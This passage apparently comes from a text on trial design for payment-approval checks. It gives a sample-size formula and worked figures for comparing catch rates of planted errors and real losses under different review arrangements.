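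The main outcomes should be money lost to real wrong payments and harm from delay, such as wages paid late because of a needless block. Auditors should judge the payments without knowing which gate handled them. The analysis should count teams under the arrangement they were assigned, even if they switch the gate off. Otherwise, if half the teams disabled a gate because it was annoying, it would be judged only on the teams that kept it.

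The number of cases needed for each arrangement is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the trial should distinguish, and the constant 7.85 gives it an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial needs about 216 planted errors per arrangement to distinguish a catch rate of 66% from one of 78%, which is about the gap between single and double checks in Westbrook's trial.

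Real losses take much longer to compare. In the earlier payment example, 0.2% of payments were wrong and got through with fixed rules alone. The rate was 0.135% when a person also examined the ten riskiest. Telling these rates apart would take about 62,000 payments under each arrangement, or 155 days at 400 payments a day. The real number would be higher because payments handled by the same team are not fully independent.

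A trial of this size could also answer the question that Hsu and colleagues leave open. If companies lose less money under the arrangements that catch more planted errors, they could rely mainly on planted errors to test later changes. Otherwise, they would have to keep auditing real payments, however well their reviewers do on the planted errors.
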